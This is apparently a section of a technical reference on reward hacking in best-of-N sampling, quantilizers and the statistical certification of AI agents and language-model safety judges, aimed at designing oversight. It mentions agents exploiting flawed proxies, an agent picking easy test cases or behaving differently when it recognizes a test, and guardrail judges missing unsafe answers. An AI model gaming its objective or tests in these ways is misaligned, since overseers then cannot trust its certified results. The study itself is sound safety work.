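Goodhart's law can apply to best-of-N even without any training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. When a plan wins through lucky simulator runs, fresh runs correct the estimate. But a reward model usually makes the same mistake each time it scores the same answer, so scoring the answer again won't usually expose the mistake.

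Only the ranks of the proxy scores matter. Let u be an answer's rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that rank. The average true quality of the answer that best-of-N selects is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

As N grows, the factor N · uᴺ⁻¹ puts more of its weight on the top ranks. With 64 answers, nearly half of the weight is on the top 1%. In the limit, V(N) approaches the average quality of the very highest-scoring answers. If that average is lower than V(N) at some smaller N, best-of-N must eventually get worse as N increases.

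Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true quality proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the proxy percentile written as a fraction. True quality peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. With the peak scaled to 1, the averages are as follows.

| Answers drawn | Average proxy rank | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
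| 156 | 0.994 | 0.19 |
| 299 | 0.997 | 0.10 |

Picking the best of more than 156 answers by the proxy gives a worse result than a single random draw. With 299 answers, the certificate that the pick is in the top 1% is still valid, but in this example the top 1% by the proxy are poor answers by the true objective.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that V(N) can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) has at most one peak, and a developer who finds it can stop there. If Q always rises, more answers never lower V(N). The paper also identifies which kinds of error make Q start to fall, assuming that true quality has an upper and a lower limit.

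| Errors in the proxy | True quality as N grows |
| --- | --- |
| Normally distributed, equally large for all answers | Keeps rising toward the maximum |
| Laplace, with somewhat more extreme values | Levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, with very extreme values | Eventually falls back to that of a random answer |
| Normally distributed, but largest for bad answers | Can end below that of a random answer |

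The last row is worrying because reward models may well be least reliable on strange, bad answers. In one simulation where best-of-N failed, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model on real data, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. But 32 answers per prompt are too few to show much about the top 1%. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, there was no clear drop in accuracy with any reward model that saw both question and answer. When they hid the question from one of the models, accuracy peaked at four answers and fell by six percentage points by 256.

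A safety filter doesn't necessarily help, because the filter is also a proxy. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that maximizing the reward can amplify the filter's mistakes. If 1% of the answers that pass a filter are unsafe, and the reward model scores these above all others, the best of 100 passing answers is unsafe 63% of the time.

### HedgeTune

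Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the peak is called HedgeTune. It needs a set of answers with known true quality.

1. Collect a proxy score and a true score for each answer.
2. Convert the proxy scores to ranks between 0 and 1.
3. Find the N at which the average true quality stops rising, by solving ∫ Q(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0.
4. Round N to a whole number and use it for later searches.

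The expression 1 + N · ln u is negative for low ranks and positive for high ones, because a larger N moves probability from the low ranks to the high ones. At the solution, the effects of this shift on true quality cancel. In the example above, the solution is N = √156, or about 12.5, and 12 and 13 answers do equally well.

HedgeTune can also tune "soft" best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely. A temperature setting controls how strongly the choice favors high scores.

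Khalaf and colleagues ran an experiment on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. Their proxy agreed with the true score except among the top-scoring summaries, whose order they reversed. They measured success by how often the chosen summary was at least 10% better than a random one. With only the top 5% reversed, well-tuned soft best-of-N did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. This shows how much harm a proxy can do when it misranks only a small share of summaries, but the researchers introduced the error themselves, and it was exactly the kind that tuning can correct.

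In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used proxies with natural faults. They trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, and treated AlpacaRM's scores as the true quality. As N grew, some proxies first raised true quality and then lowered it, and in those cases soft best-of-N could reach the same peak and stay close to it. Other proxies lowered quality from the start, so the best choice was a single random answer. A few lowered quality at first and raised it only at large N, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the later improvement.

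The calibration happens only once, but someone has to supply the true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge or a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. The "true" score is then only a better proxy, and HedgeTune won't detect any error that both proxies share.

The method also gives no confidence level for its result. The result for 100 answers depends mostly on the top 1% of ranks, and a set of 1,000 labelled answers has only about ten answers in that range. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out a decline at values of N larger than the pool. In one of their simulations, true quality was still rising at 512 answers, even though their theory shows that it must eventually fall. Their audit chooses a limit on N using half of the labelled data and tests it on the other half. This at least shows whether the limit helps on data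 that wasn't used to choose it.

### What a stopping rule has to know

Could a rule find the turning point without any true scores? Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, propose one for questions with a right answer. It splits the reward scores into two bell-shaped clusters and treats the higher cluster as the correct answers. If the wrong answers have a lower mean but a wider spread, their highest score eventually overtakes that of the correct ones, at roughly

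N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

This estimate is very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, the estimate is about 7 answers when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 260 at 0.3, and about 270,000 at 0.2. The rule also relies on information about the true objective, because it assumes that the higher-scoring cluster is correct. If the reward model scores a common mistake above the correct answer, the rule treats the wrong cluster as correct.

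Some such outside information is necessary. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that compares customer-service systems using scores from a language-model judge whose bias may differ from system to system. The paper proves that for any procedure that uses only these scores, there are two situations with identical scores but different best systems. In at least one of them, the procedure picks the wrong system at least half the time, however many scores it collects.

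A bound such as η or θ rules out enough of these situations to make a guarantee possible. Without such a bound, the procedure needs measurements of the true objective. Ao and colleagues have human experts review some cases and use the reviews to correct the judge's scores. Suppose the judge gives system A an average of 0.80 and system B 0.75, and the reviews show that it overrates A by 0.10 and B by 0.02. The corrected scores are 0.70 and 0.73, so B is better.

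If experts review mainly the cases where the judge seems unsure, a plain average of their verdicts can stay wrong no matter how many cases they review. Ao and colleagues instead select cases at random with known probabilities, which may be higher where the judge is less reliable. A reviewed case that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times in the correction, which removes the bias. The company can put a confidence sequence around each corrected average and stop at any time without losing its 1 − δ guarantee, which now applies to the experts' scores instead of the judge's. In a test on support tickets, the method found the best system in all 40 trials and cut the cost of reviews by about 90%.

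A proxy can also reduce the number of true evaluations needed without replacing any of them. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) pairs every trial with a proxy prediction for the same customer. If the prediction is unusually high for the option on trial, the customer probably accounts for part of the result, so the method subtracts part of the excess. This removes noise even if the predictions are too high or too low on average. With a correlation of ρ between prediction and result, the number of trials falls to about 1 − ρ² of what it was, or 36% for a correlation of 0.8. In a replay of car-loan pricing data, the reduction reached 61%.

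These methods compare the averages of a few options, each of which gets many true evaluations. They don't solve the case of the 10,000 solutions, because random reviews would almost never reach the bad one. The most useful single measurement in that case is the true score of the solution the search has already selected. It would reveal the −100 immediately, if someone can measure it before the solution goes into use.

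## Limiting selection instead of setting a target

A company that can't measure the true score of its chosen plan can still limit how strongly the search favors any particular plan. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed a way to do this in 2015. Her "quantilizer" picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, ranked by the objective. The reference distribution might contain the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

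### The C/q bound

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition that amounts to three steps.

1. Rank all solutions by the objective, best first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the solutions' reference probabilities, until the total reaches q. If the last solution would take the total past q, count only the part that fits.
3. Pick one of the counted solutions at random, with probability equal to its counted share divided by q.

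For example, if a program produces the highest-scoring plan, A, 0.4% of the time and the second-highest, B, 1% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer picks A 40% of the time and B 60%. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the reference distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer over the plans the program can produce.

Let D(a) be the probability of solution a under the reference distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The third step ensures that Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q, so the selection pressure is at most 1/q. Now give each solution a hidden cost c(a), which is harm that the objective leaves out. If no cost is negative and the average cost under the reference distribution is C, then

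expected cost = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) · c(a) / q = C/q

If a disaster has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, C is the probability of disaster. With C = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most 1% of the time. This bound holds without anyone knowing which plans are disastrous, and even if the objective ranks every disastrous plan at the top, in which case a maximizer would always choose one.

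Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher average objective. If a strategy made some solution more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, all the hidden cost might lie on that solution, and the strategy would exceed the limit. Each solution can therefore have a probability of at most D(a)/q, and the average objective is highest when the highest-ranked solutions get this maximum until the probabilities add up to 1.

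### Stopping at a cutoff is quantilizing

A stopping rule can produce exactly the same choices. The derivation is this reference's own, though each step is standard. Fix a cutoff score in advance such that a fraction q of the reference distribution reaches it. Draw solutions independently and accept the first one that reaches the cutoff. The search accepts solution a on draw t if the first t − 1 draws all fail and the next draw is a, so for any solution above the cutoff

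P(accept a) = D(a) + (1 − q) · D(a) + (1 − q)² · D(a) + … = D(a)/q

This is the quantilizer's probability. If several solutions tie at the cutoff, the search has to accept them with a suitable probability. Each draw succeeds with probability q, so the search takes 1/q draws on average, or 100 for the top 1%. *Greedy Poisson Rejection Sampling* (2023) states the more general result that the average number of draws in rejection sampling equals the limit on how much more likely any solution can become.

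Stopping at a good enough solution limits selection pressure in this procedure because it can only accept or reject what a fixed source produces, whereas an agent told to find a good enough plan may search in any way. The limit also covers solutions that consist of building something else. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely hand its work to a maximizer if plans to do so are rare in the reference distribution. If such plans make up one in a million draws from that distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer selects one at most once in 10,000 draws.

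Best-of-N similarly makes no solution a more than N times as likely as it is under D. It can return a only if a appears among the N draws, which has probability at most N · D(a) by the union bound. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, observe that every rule for selecting from a fixed number of draws has a limit of this kind.

Rules that choose when to stop have one too. *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, a 2024 paper on compressing data, proves that a rule needs at least as many draws on average as the largest factor by which it raises any solution's probability. This is because a rule can only return a solution it has drawn, and the expected number of times it draws solution a is D(a) multiplied by the average number of draws. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most C times the average number of draws, whatever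 score the rule waits for.

The rule for Pandora's box is therefore a quantilizer whenever the fair cap is known. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it compares with best-of-N as follows.

| Rule | Average draws | Average score | Largest increase in any solution's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the first in the top 10% | 10 | 0.950 | 10 times |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 10 times |
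| Best of 19 | 19 | 0.950 | 19 times |

Another common way to restrict selection is to limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference distribution, but this protects much less against rare disasters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a bound of ln N − (N − 1)/N on this divergence for best-of-N, which is about 3.6 for N = 100. But a policy with a divergence of only 0.6 could raise the probability of a 1-in-10,000 disaster to 10% if it scaled everything else down in proportion. That policy makes the disaster 1,000 times more likely, while best-of-100 makes it at most 100 times more likely.

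### Where a small C could come from

The bound is a multiple of the reference distribution's expected cost, so it is useless if that cost is large or unknown. By the earlier formula for a top fraction, it takes 29,956 disaster-free draws to show with 95% confidence that disasters make up at most 0.01% of the distribution, and someone has to check the true outcome of each draw.

Testing the quantilizer directly takes far fewer checks. If 299 of its choices include no disasters, the company has 95% confidence that the disaster rate is at most 1%, the same limit the bound would have given. Each choice takes about 100 draws, so the total number of draws is nearly the same, but people examine 299 outcomes instead of 29,956. The bound is more useful when evidence about the reference distribution already exists, as it might in decades of dispatchers' records. It also covers any objective the company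 adopts later, whereas a test of the quantilizer covers only the objective in use.

A quantilizer needs probabilities, but records of human behavior usually show only one action in each situation. A very accurate model of a dispatcher might predict a single plan with near certainty, which leaves almost nothing to select from. A less accurate model offers more plans, but some of them come from the model's errors, and no dispatcher's record shows that those plans are safe.

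The agent must also choose only actions that the reference distribution can produce. Carey includes Taylor's result that a strategy has no guarantee if it gives any probability to an action whose reference probability is zero. If an engineer improves the selected plan by hand, the plan keeps its certificate for ranking in the top 1% but loses the limit on hidden cost.

### Hidden benefits

The proof fails if some costs are negative, meaning that some solutions are better than the objective indicates. Suppose half of the program's plans have a hidden cost of 1 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 1. The average cost is zero, so the bound C/q is also zero. But if the objective ranks the harmful plans above the others, a quantilizer with q of 0.5 or less always incurs a cost of 1.

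Carey extends the guarantee to hidden benefits of at most b, but the guaranteed performance falls by a further b · (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.01, hidden benefits of only 0.01 lower it by 0.99, because the quantilizer may discard the 99% of solutions that have them. Carey also works out which strategy has the best guarantee under other assumptions.

| What the objective may leave out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
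| --- | --- |
| Unlimited harm, limited benefits | Quantilizing |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefits | Maximizing or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefits | Imitating the reference distribution |

In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey argues that an AI system acting freely in the world belongs in the last row, since its actions could have enormous unforeseen effects, good or bad. In its announcement, MIRI likewise mentions that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. The reference distribution's good and bad effects may cancel out, but a quantilizer can multiply the bad ones without keeping the good ones.

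For narrower tasks, Carey considers the question open. Quantilizing works only if doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and if the objective and the demonstrations together convey everything that matters. People can also repair some losses. If dispatchers notice that the new plans no longer leave time for helping elderly customers, the company can add this help to the objective, but it can't add benefits that nobody knew about.

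Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed objective. In one, a one-legged robot that should hop forward was scored on how far it leaned forward. Reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers beat it every time. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the top demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the proof. The top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is also just about four games.

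### Choosing q

The list of 10,000 solutions, whose top scorer is a disaster worth −100, shows how much the average true score depends on q. If the other scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 and every solution is equally likely under the reference distribution, the averages are as follows.

| q | Average true score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (one random draw) | 0.44 |
| 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | −0.11 |
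| Maximizer | −100 |

The 0.01-quantilizer picks the disaster only 1% of the time, but that is enough to make it worse than a random draw. Lowering q from 0.15 to 0.01 raises the average ordinary score by only 0.06 and makes the disaster 15 times as likely. *When to use quantilization* likewise concludes that, in general, imitation is usually the better choice unless there is a "sweet spot" of fairly common actions that do much better than average.

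Stuart Armstrong, who argued that satisficers tend to become maximizers, described two ways to choose q badly in 2017. If q is too large, most of the selected actions are mediocre. If it is too small, all of them may be harmful. The earlier example in which true quality peaks at the 92nd percentile shows the second failure. The top 1% has an average quality of 0.16, below the 0.19 of a random draw, while the top 15% averages 0.80. The C/q bound still holds in such cases, but it permits a result nobody would want. If every high-scoring action is harmful, no value of q helps, because the objective itself is bad.

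Armstrong also suggested choosing among all actions whose scores are within some percentage of the maximum. This avoids mediocre choices but no longer limits selection pressure. It would select the disaster on the list of 10,000, as a small tolerance would.

### Moving the cutoff

The equivalence with threshold stopping holds only if the cutoff doesn't depend on the draws it is applied to. If an engineer draws 10,000 plans, looks at the scores and sets the cutoff just below the highest, the result is best-of-10,000. A disastrous plan that outscores all others and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on each draw is then selected 63% of the time instead of 1%.

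The company can estimate the cutoff from a separate pilot sample. If it takes the eleventh-highest of 1,000 pilot scores and then starts again with fresh draws, the search takes exactly 100 draws on average, provided scores don't tie, and the expected cost is at most 100C. Using the highest pilot score would be a serious mistake, because that score is sometimes so extreme that the average number of further draws is infinite and the bound on cost no longer holds.

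Sriraman and Block give a version that needs no pilot. They add a penalty to best-of-N for making answers more than M times as likely, and the optimal policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. To approximate it, they draw N answers and pick at random from the best N/M, rounded up. With M = 100 and N = 10,000, they pick from the best 100. The cutoff score depends on the draws, but the fraction is fixed, so no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely, however large N is.

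### Repeated choices

The bound applies to one choice. If the company picks a new plan from the top 1% every day, and each day's reference distribution has an independent 0.01% chance of disaster, the risks add up quickly.

| Days | Chance of disaster, reference distribution | Highest chance, 0.01-quantilizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 365 | 3.6% | 97% |

Here the expected number of disasters is still at most 100 times the reference figure, but that no longer holds when choices are harmful only in combination. Suppose a shift pattern is harmless on any one day but causes an accident if the company uses it three days in a row. If the reference distribution picks it on 1 day in 1,000, the chance of picking it on all of any given three days is one in a billion. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses separately each day can raise the daily chance to 1 in 10 and the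 three-day chance to 1 in 1,000, a million times the reference chance. With T choices, the factor can reach (1/q)ᵀ.

One solution is to treat the whole sequence as a single choice. The company draws complete weekly schedules and picks one from the top 1%, which restores the factor of 100 but gives up much of the improvement. If each day's score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, separate daily choices average 0.995, while a weekly schedule from the top 1% averages only about 0.78 per day, because a random schedule seldom has seven very good days.

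*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) avoids the accumulation in a simpler setting, where an agent can pick a state of its environment and stay there. In some states, called corrupt, the reported reward is false. The agent chooses at random among states whose reported reward exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many states may be corrupt. With 100 corrupt states out of 10,000, the threshold is 0.9. If the true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1,000 states qualify, so the agent has roughly a 10% chance of picking a corrupt one. An agent that seeks the highest reported reward could end up in a corrupt state every time.

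Vanessa Kosoy's "quantilal control" (2018) handles longer sequences of decisions in an environment with finitely many states and known probabilities. It limits how much more time the agent spends in any state than a reference policy does. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

average reward − η · (largest ratio of time in a state to the reference policy's time there)

where η is the reference policy's average hidden cost, or an upper limit on it. The largest ratio plays the role of 1/q, so the second term is the worst hidden cost the agent could incur. For example, if drivers exceed their hours 0.1% of the time under current practice and 2% under a new policy, the ratio is at least 20. With η = 0.001, the new policy has to earn at least 0.019 more reward than current practice to be worth choosing.

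Kosoy proved that an algorithm can compute such a policy in polynomial time, so the method is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The guarantee assumes that hidden harm belongs to individual states and adds up over time. It can cover the three-day shift pattern only if each state includes the previous two days' shifts. Designers therefore have to know roughly how far back a harmful combination could reach, even if they don't know what the harm is.

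### Good solutions that the reference distribution rarely produces

The 1/q limit applies to good solutions as well as bad ones. If one draw in a billion is a cure for a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in ten million attempts. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves a related result for best-of-N with an accurate reward. Best-of-N can match a better policy, within a permitted shortfall, if that policy's answers are rarely more than M times as likely as they are under the original model and N is at least 2M · ln(1/ε), where ε is part of the shortfall. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 920 draws. Sriraman and Block prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, some problems require at least M draws under any selection rule.

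To find a one-in-a-million solution reliably, the company needs a q of around one in a million, and the bound then allows equally rare disasters. Using one quantilizer's output as the reference distribution for another doesn't avoid this, because two rounds at q = 0.01 can multiply a disaster's probability by up to 10,000. The company can escape the trade-off only with information that separates good rare solutions from bad ones, or with a source that produces good solutions more often. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry in the discussion forum's glossary, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build. That seems too pessimistic for choosing among a language model's answers, where a quantilizer needs only a cutoff and a loop. It is fairer for an agent expected to find plans that no person would think of, because those plans are the rarest in a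 human reference distribution.

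## What an overseer can do with a certificate

Suppose the delivery company wants an AI agent to send routing plans to drivers without a dispatcher checking them, and the city's transport authority has to approve this first. A plan fails if it breaks a safety rule, such as the legal limit on drivers' hours. The authority wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. It can accept the agent, reject it or ask for more evidence, depending on the number of failures in 299 independent trials.

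- No failures: accept. An agent that fails more than 1% of the time would get this result less than 5% of the time.
- Seven or more failures: reject. An agent within the limit would do this badly at most about 3% of the time.
- One to six failures: ask for more evidence, because the result fits failure rates on both sides of the limit.

An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If the authority rejected every agent that failed even once, it would turn away most agents of this quality.

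But asking for more evidence can weaken the guarantee. One failure in 473 trials also supports a limit of 1%, so after one failure in 299 trials the authority might ask for another 174. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The authority can prevent this by planning both stages in advance and giving each a share of δ, or by using a confidence sequence.

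### Who runs the test

The error probability δ accounts for bad luck in a random sample, but not for a company repeating the test until it passes. If the company tries 20 versions of an agent, each with a failure rate of 1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 299 trials without a failure. Even an agent with twice the permitted failure rate will probably pass within 300 attempts. Those attempts take only about 15,000 simulator runs in total, because the company can stop each one at the first failure.

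The authority can't fix this by demanding a smaller δ. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that whoever ran the test chose the trials or the scores to get a pass. With δ = 0.05, a bad agent has up to a 14.5% chance of getting a certificate. Cutting δ to 0.001 lowers that limit only to 10.1%.

A certificate from the agent itself is weaker still, because the agent can pick easy cases and may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Using a copy of the agent as the scorer doesn't help much, because the copy is likely to make the same mistakes.

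The authority should therefore choose the limit and δ before anyone sees results, draw the test days itself, appoint scorers who gain nothing from a pass, and require the company to register every attempt. The company can still pay for the work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and that the acceptable level of risk should ideally be chosen through collective deliberation. Dividing the roles this way makes sense because a looser standard saves the company money, while other people bear the added risk.

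### One failure in a million

A 1% limit is far too high for a failure that could kill someone, such as sending a loaded van over a bridge too weak to carry it. If the authority wants a limit of one in a million, the formula for clean trials gives

n ≥ ln(1/0.05) / ln(1/(1 − 0.000001)) ≈ 2,996,000

or about three million trials without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. A useful approximation is that 95% confidence takes three clean trials for every one in the limit, so one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

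Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing intervention, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. By this formula, the confidence in that conclusion is only 63%. Reaching 95% would take another two million miles without intervention.

Even if simulating three million plans takes little compute, someone still has to score them. At one minute per plan, human reviewers would need about 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time work for one person. An agent that meets the limit can also still fail. If it sends out 10,000 plans a day, a failure rate of one in a million allows one failure every 100 days on average.

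Redundancy can reduce the number of trials needed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. The company could add a separate program that checks every plan for weak bridges. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent and the checker each fail at most once in 1,000 cases takes about 7,400 trials in total, all without a failure.

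But these trials don't show that the failures are independent. If both programs use the same map, a wrong entry can cause both to fail. Suppose the agent fails once in 1,000 plans, and a tenth of those failures come from map errors that the checker shares. The checker then passes a bad plan at least once in 10,000, which is 100 times the intended limit. Ruling out a rate above the limit by testing alone takes three million trials of the two programs together.

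### When a language model scores the trials

Because human review is slow, developers increasingly use language models as judges. Some of these judges, called guardrail models, classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The authority then needs to know how often the judge is wrong.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) presents a method for certifying a language model judge. The method belongs to the same family as Li and Long's certificate for answer-sampling recipes, but it lets developers use the same labelled examples to train the judge and to certify it.

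Normally, a judge's error on its own training examples is too low, because training fits the judge to those examples. Lamb and colleagues correct for this by limiting how much the judge can learn. They start with an existing guardrail model, leave its weights unchanged, and train a very small add-on called an adaptor. They then compress the adaptor into a file and count its bits. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

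kl(observed error, true error) ≤ ( L · ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) ) / n

where n is the number of examples and L is the length of the file in bits, plus a few bits to record that length. The function kl is the same measure of distance between two error rates as in Li and Long's certificate.

The L · ln 2 term works like a union bound. There are 2⁸⁰ possible files of 80 bits, so each gets roughly 2⁻⁸⁰ of δ. The limit holds whichever file training produces, and however training arrives at it.

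Lamb and colleagues reduced one adaptor from 576 bits to 80 by using one scaling factor for all layers. If a judge with an 80-bit adaptor has an observed error rate of 17%, the certified limit on its error rate is about 36% with 792 examples and about 18% with 300,000. Standard adaptors usually made fewer mistakes on test data, but they were so large that their certified limit was 100% in every case.

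The table shows the results for the small adaptors on five guardrail models, at 95% confidence. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the five models.

| Data set | Labelled examples | Error on separate test data | Certified limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egida (attempts to provoke unsafe answers) | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation (user prompts only) | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
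| Aegis 2.0 (prompts and answers) | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails (answers only) | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

The limits on BeaverTails are tight, at most about two percentage points above the test error. But these judges are still wrong about one time in six, and a tighter limit would not change that.

The authority could instead test the finished judge on fresh examples. With 300 new labelled examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit about seven percentage points above the observed error, so a judge with an observed error of 17% would get a limit of about 24%. Lamb and colleagues found that, on the two smallest data sets, setting aside about 10% or more of the examples for testing gave tighter limits than their method. Their method is most useful when labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside. A fresh test also lets the authority collect the examples itself. The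 PAC-Bayes limit requires that the examples had no influence on the original guardrail model. Lamb and colleagues know of no such influence from their public data sets, but an outsider can't easily rule it out.

The certificate applies only while the model being judged, its system prompt, the way it samples answers and the mix of user prompts stay the same. If any of these changes, someone has to label new examples and recompute the limit. The answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, a small open-weight model, so limits computed from them don't carry over to a judge that monitors a newer model. Egida's answers came from ten models, and its certificate covers the mixture but none of the ten individually.

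### How the judge's error adds up

An unsafe answer either gets flagged or slips past the judge, and every one that slips past is a mistake by the judge. Therefore

share of unsafe answers ≤ share flagged + judge's error rate

Suppose the judge flags none of 299 answers, which limits the share it would flag to 1%. If its certified error limit is 17%, the authority can conclude that at most 18% of answers are unsafe. Even three million unflagged answers would lower that limit only to about 17%, because nearly all of it comes from the judge's error. The chances that each certificate is wrong also add up, so two certificates at 95% confidence give 90% confidence in the total.

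This calculation is pessimistic because it treats all the judge's errors as missed unsafe answers, when many may be false alarms. The authority can do much better with a limit m on the share of unsafe answers that the judge misses:

share of unsafe answers ≤ share flagged / (1 − m)

With m = 10%, a limit of 1% on flagged answers becomes a limit of about 1.1% on unsafe ones.

Establishing m takes only 29 unsafe answers, if the judge catches them all. But they have to be a random sample of the unsafe answers the system produces, since ones that testers invent may be easier to spot. If the system fails once in a million answers, finding 29 real failures takes about 29 million answers on average, and someone other than the judge has to find them. So the judge saves less human work than it seems to when failures are rare. If they are common, reviewing a random sample of the judge's decisions,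 as Ao and colleagues do, can correct its errors without much work.

### "Probably approximately aligned" policies

An overseer could ask for a guarantee based on a model of the effects of the agent's actions, instead of counting failures. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) study an agent that makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates. They score how satisfied each person would be in each possible state of society and combine the scores, for example by averaging them, into a measure of social welfare. W(s) is the expected total welfare from state s onward, discounted by a factor of γ at each step.

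A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, in any given state s, with probability at least 1 − δ,

W(s) under this policy ≥ W(s) under the best policy − ε

This is the same standard as finding a plan within ε of the best, except that it applies to whole policies and measures welfare rather than punctuality. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy exists by describing a planner that meets the standard.

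1. For each available action, simulate many possible next states with a world model, which estimates how likely each result is.
2. Ask a random sample of people how satisfied they would be in those states.
3. Repeat both steps from the simulated states, out to a fixed number of steps ahead.
4. Take the action with the highest estimated total.

The number of simulations doesn't depend on how many states the society could be in. But the proof requires a very accurate world model. For every state and action, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real probabilities and the model's must be below

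ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

where ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, so ΔW = 10. If the policy may fall short by ε = 1, a tenth of the range, the limit is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. If an action has an even chance of causing a recession, for example, the model's estimate has to be within about 0.025 percentage points of 50%. Measuring a probability that precisely at 95% confidence takes about 30 million observations by Hoeffding's inequality, and that covers only one action in one state. With γ = 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future, the limit is 10,000 times stricter for the same relative shortfall.

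The planning is also infeasible. With these numbers, two available actions, δ = 0.05 and a perfect world model, the published formulas require looking 64 steps ahead and simulating more than 10⁷⁰⁰ outcomes for a single decision. Nearly every resident of a city of a million would have to rate the outcomes. These amounts are sufficient for the proof, and a better method might need far less. But Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a better planner wouldn't make the world model more accurate. They think such policies are unlikely to be a primary tool for social decisions, because the policies would maximize "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

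Their fallback is to let any other agent choose the actions and block only the destructive ones. An action is destructive if it leads to states from which even the best policy has an expected total below ω. The planner estimates the value of each action, subtracts a margin for every source of error, and removes the actions that might fall below ω. The agent then chooses among the rest.

This works in theory with a world model of any accuracy, but a worse model needs a larger margin. If the model is bad enough, no action passes. In the example, with ω set at half the highest possible total, the model's error alone blocks every action once the divergence exceeds about 0.001. This threshold is still about 8,000 times looser than the limit for a probably approximately aligned policy.

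An action that passes the screen as "safe" can still carry a high risk of catastrophe, because the screen averages over what might happen next. An action with a 60% chance of leading to the best possible future, worth 10, and a 40% chance of total collapse, worth 0, has an average of 6. It could pass a screen with ω = 5. An overseer who cares about catastrophes would have to limit their probability directly.

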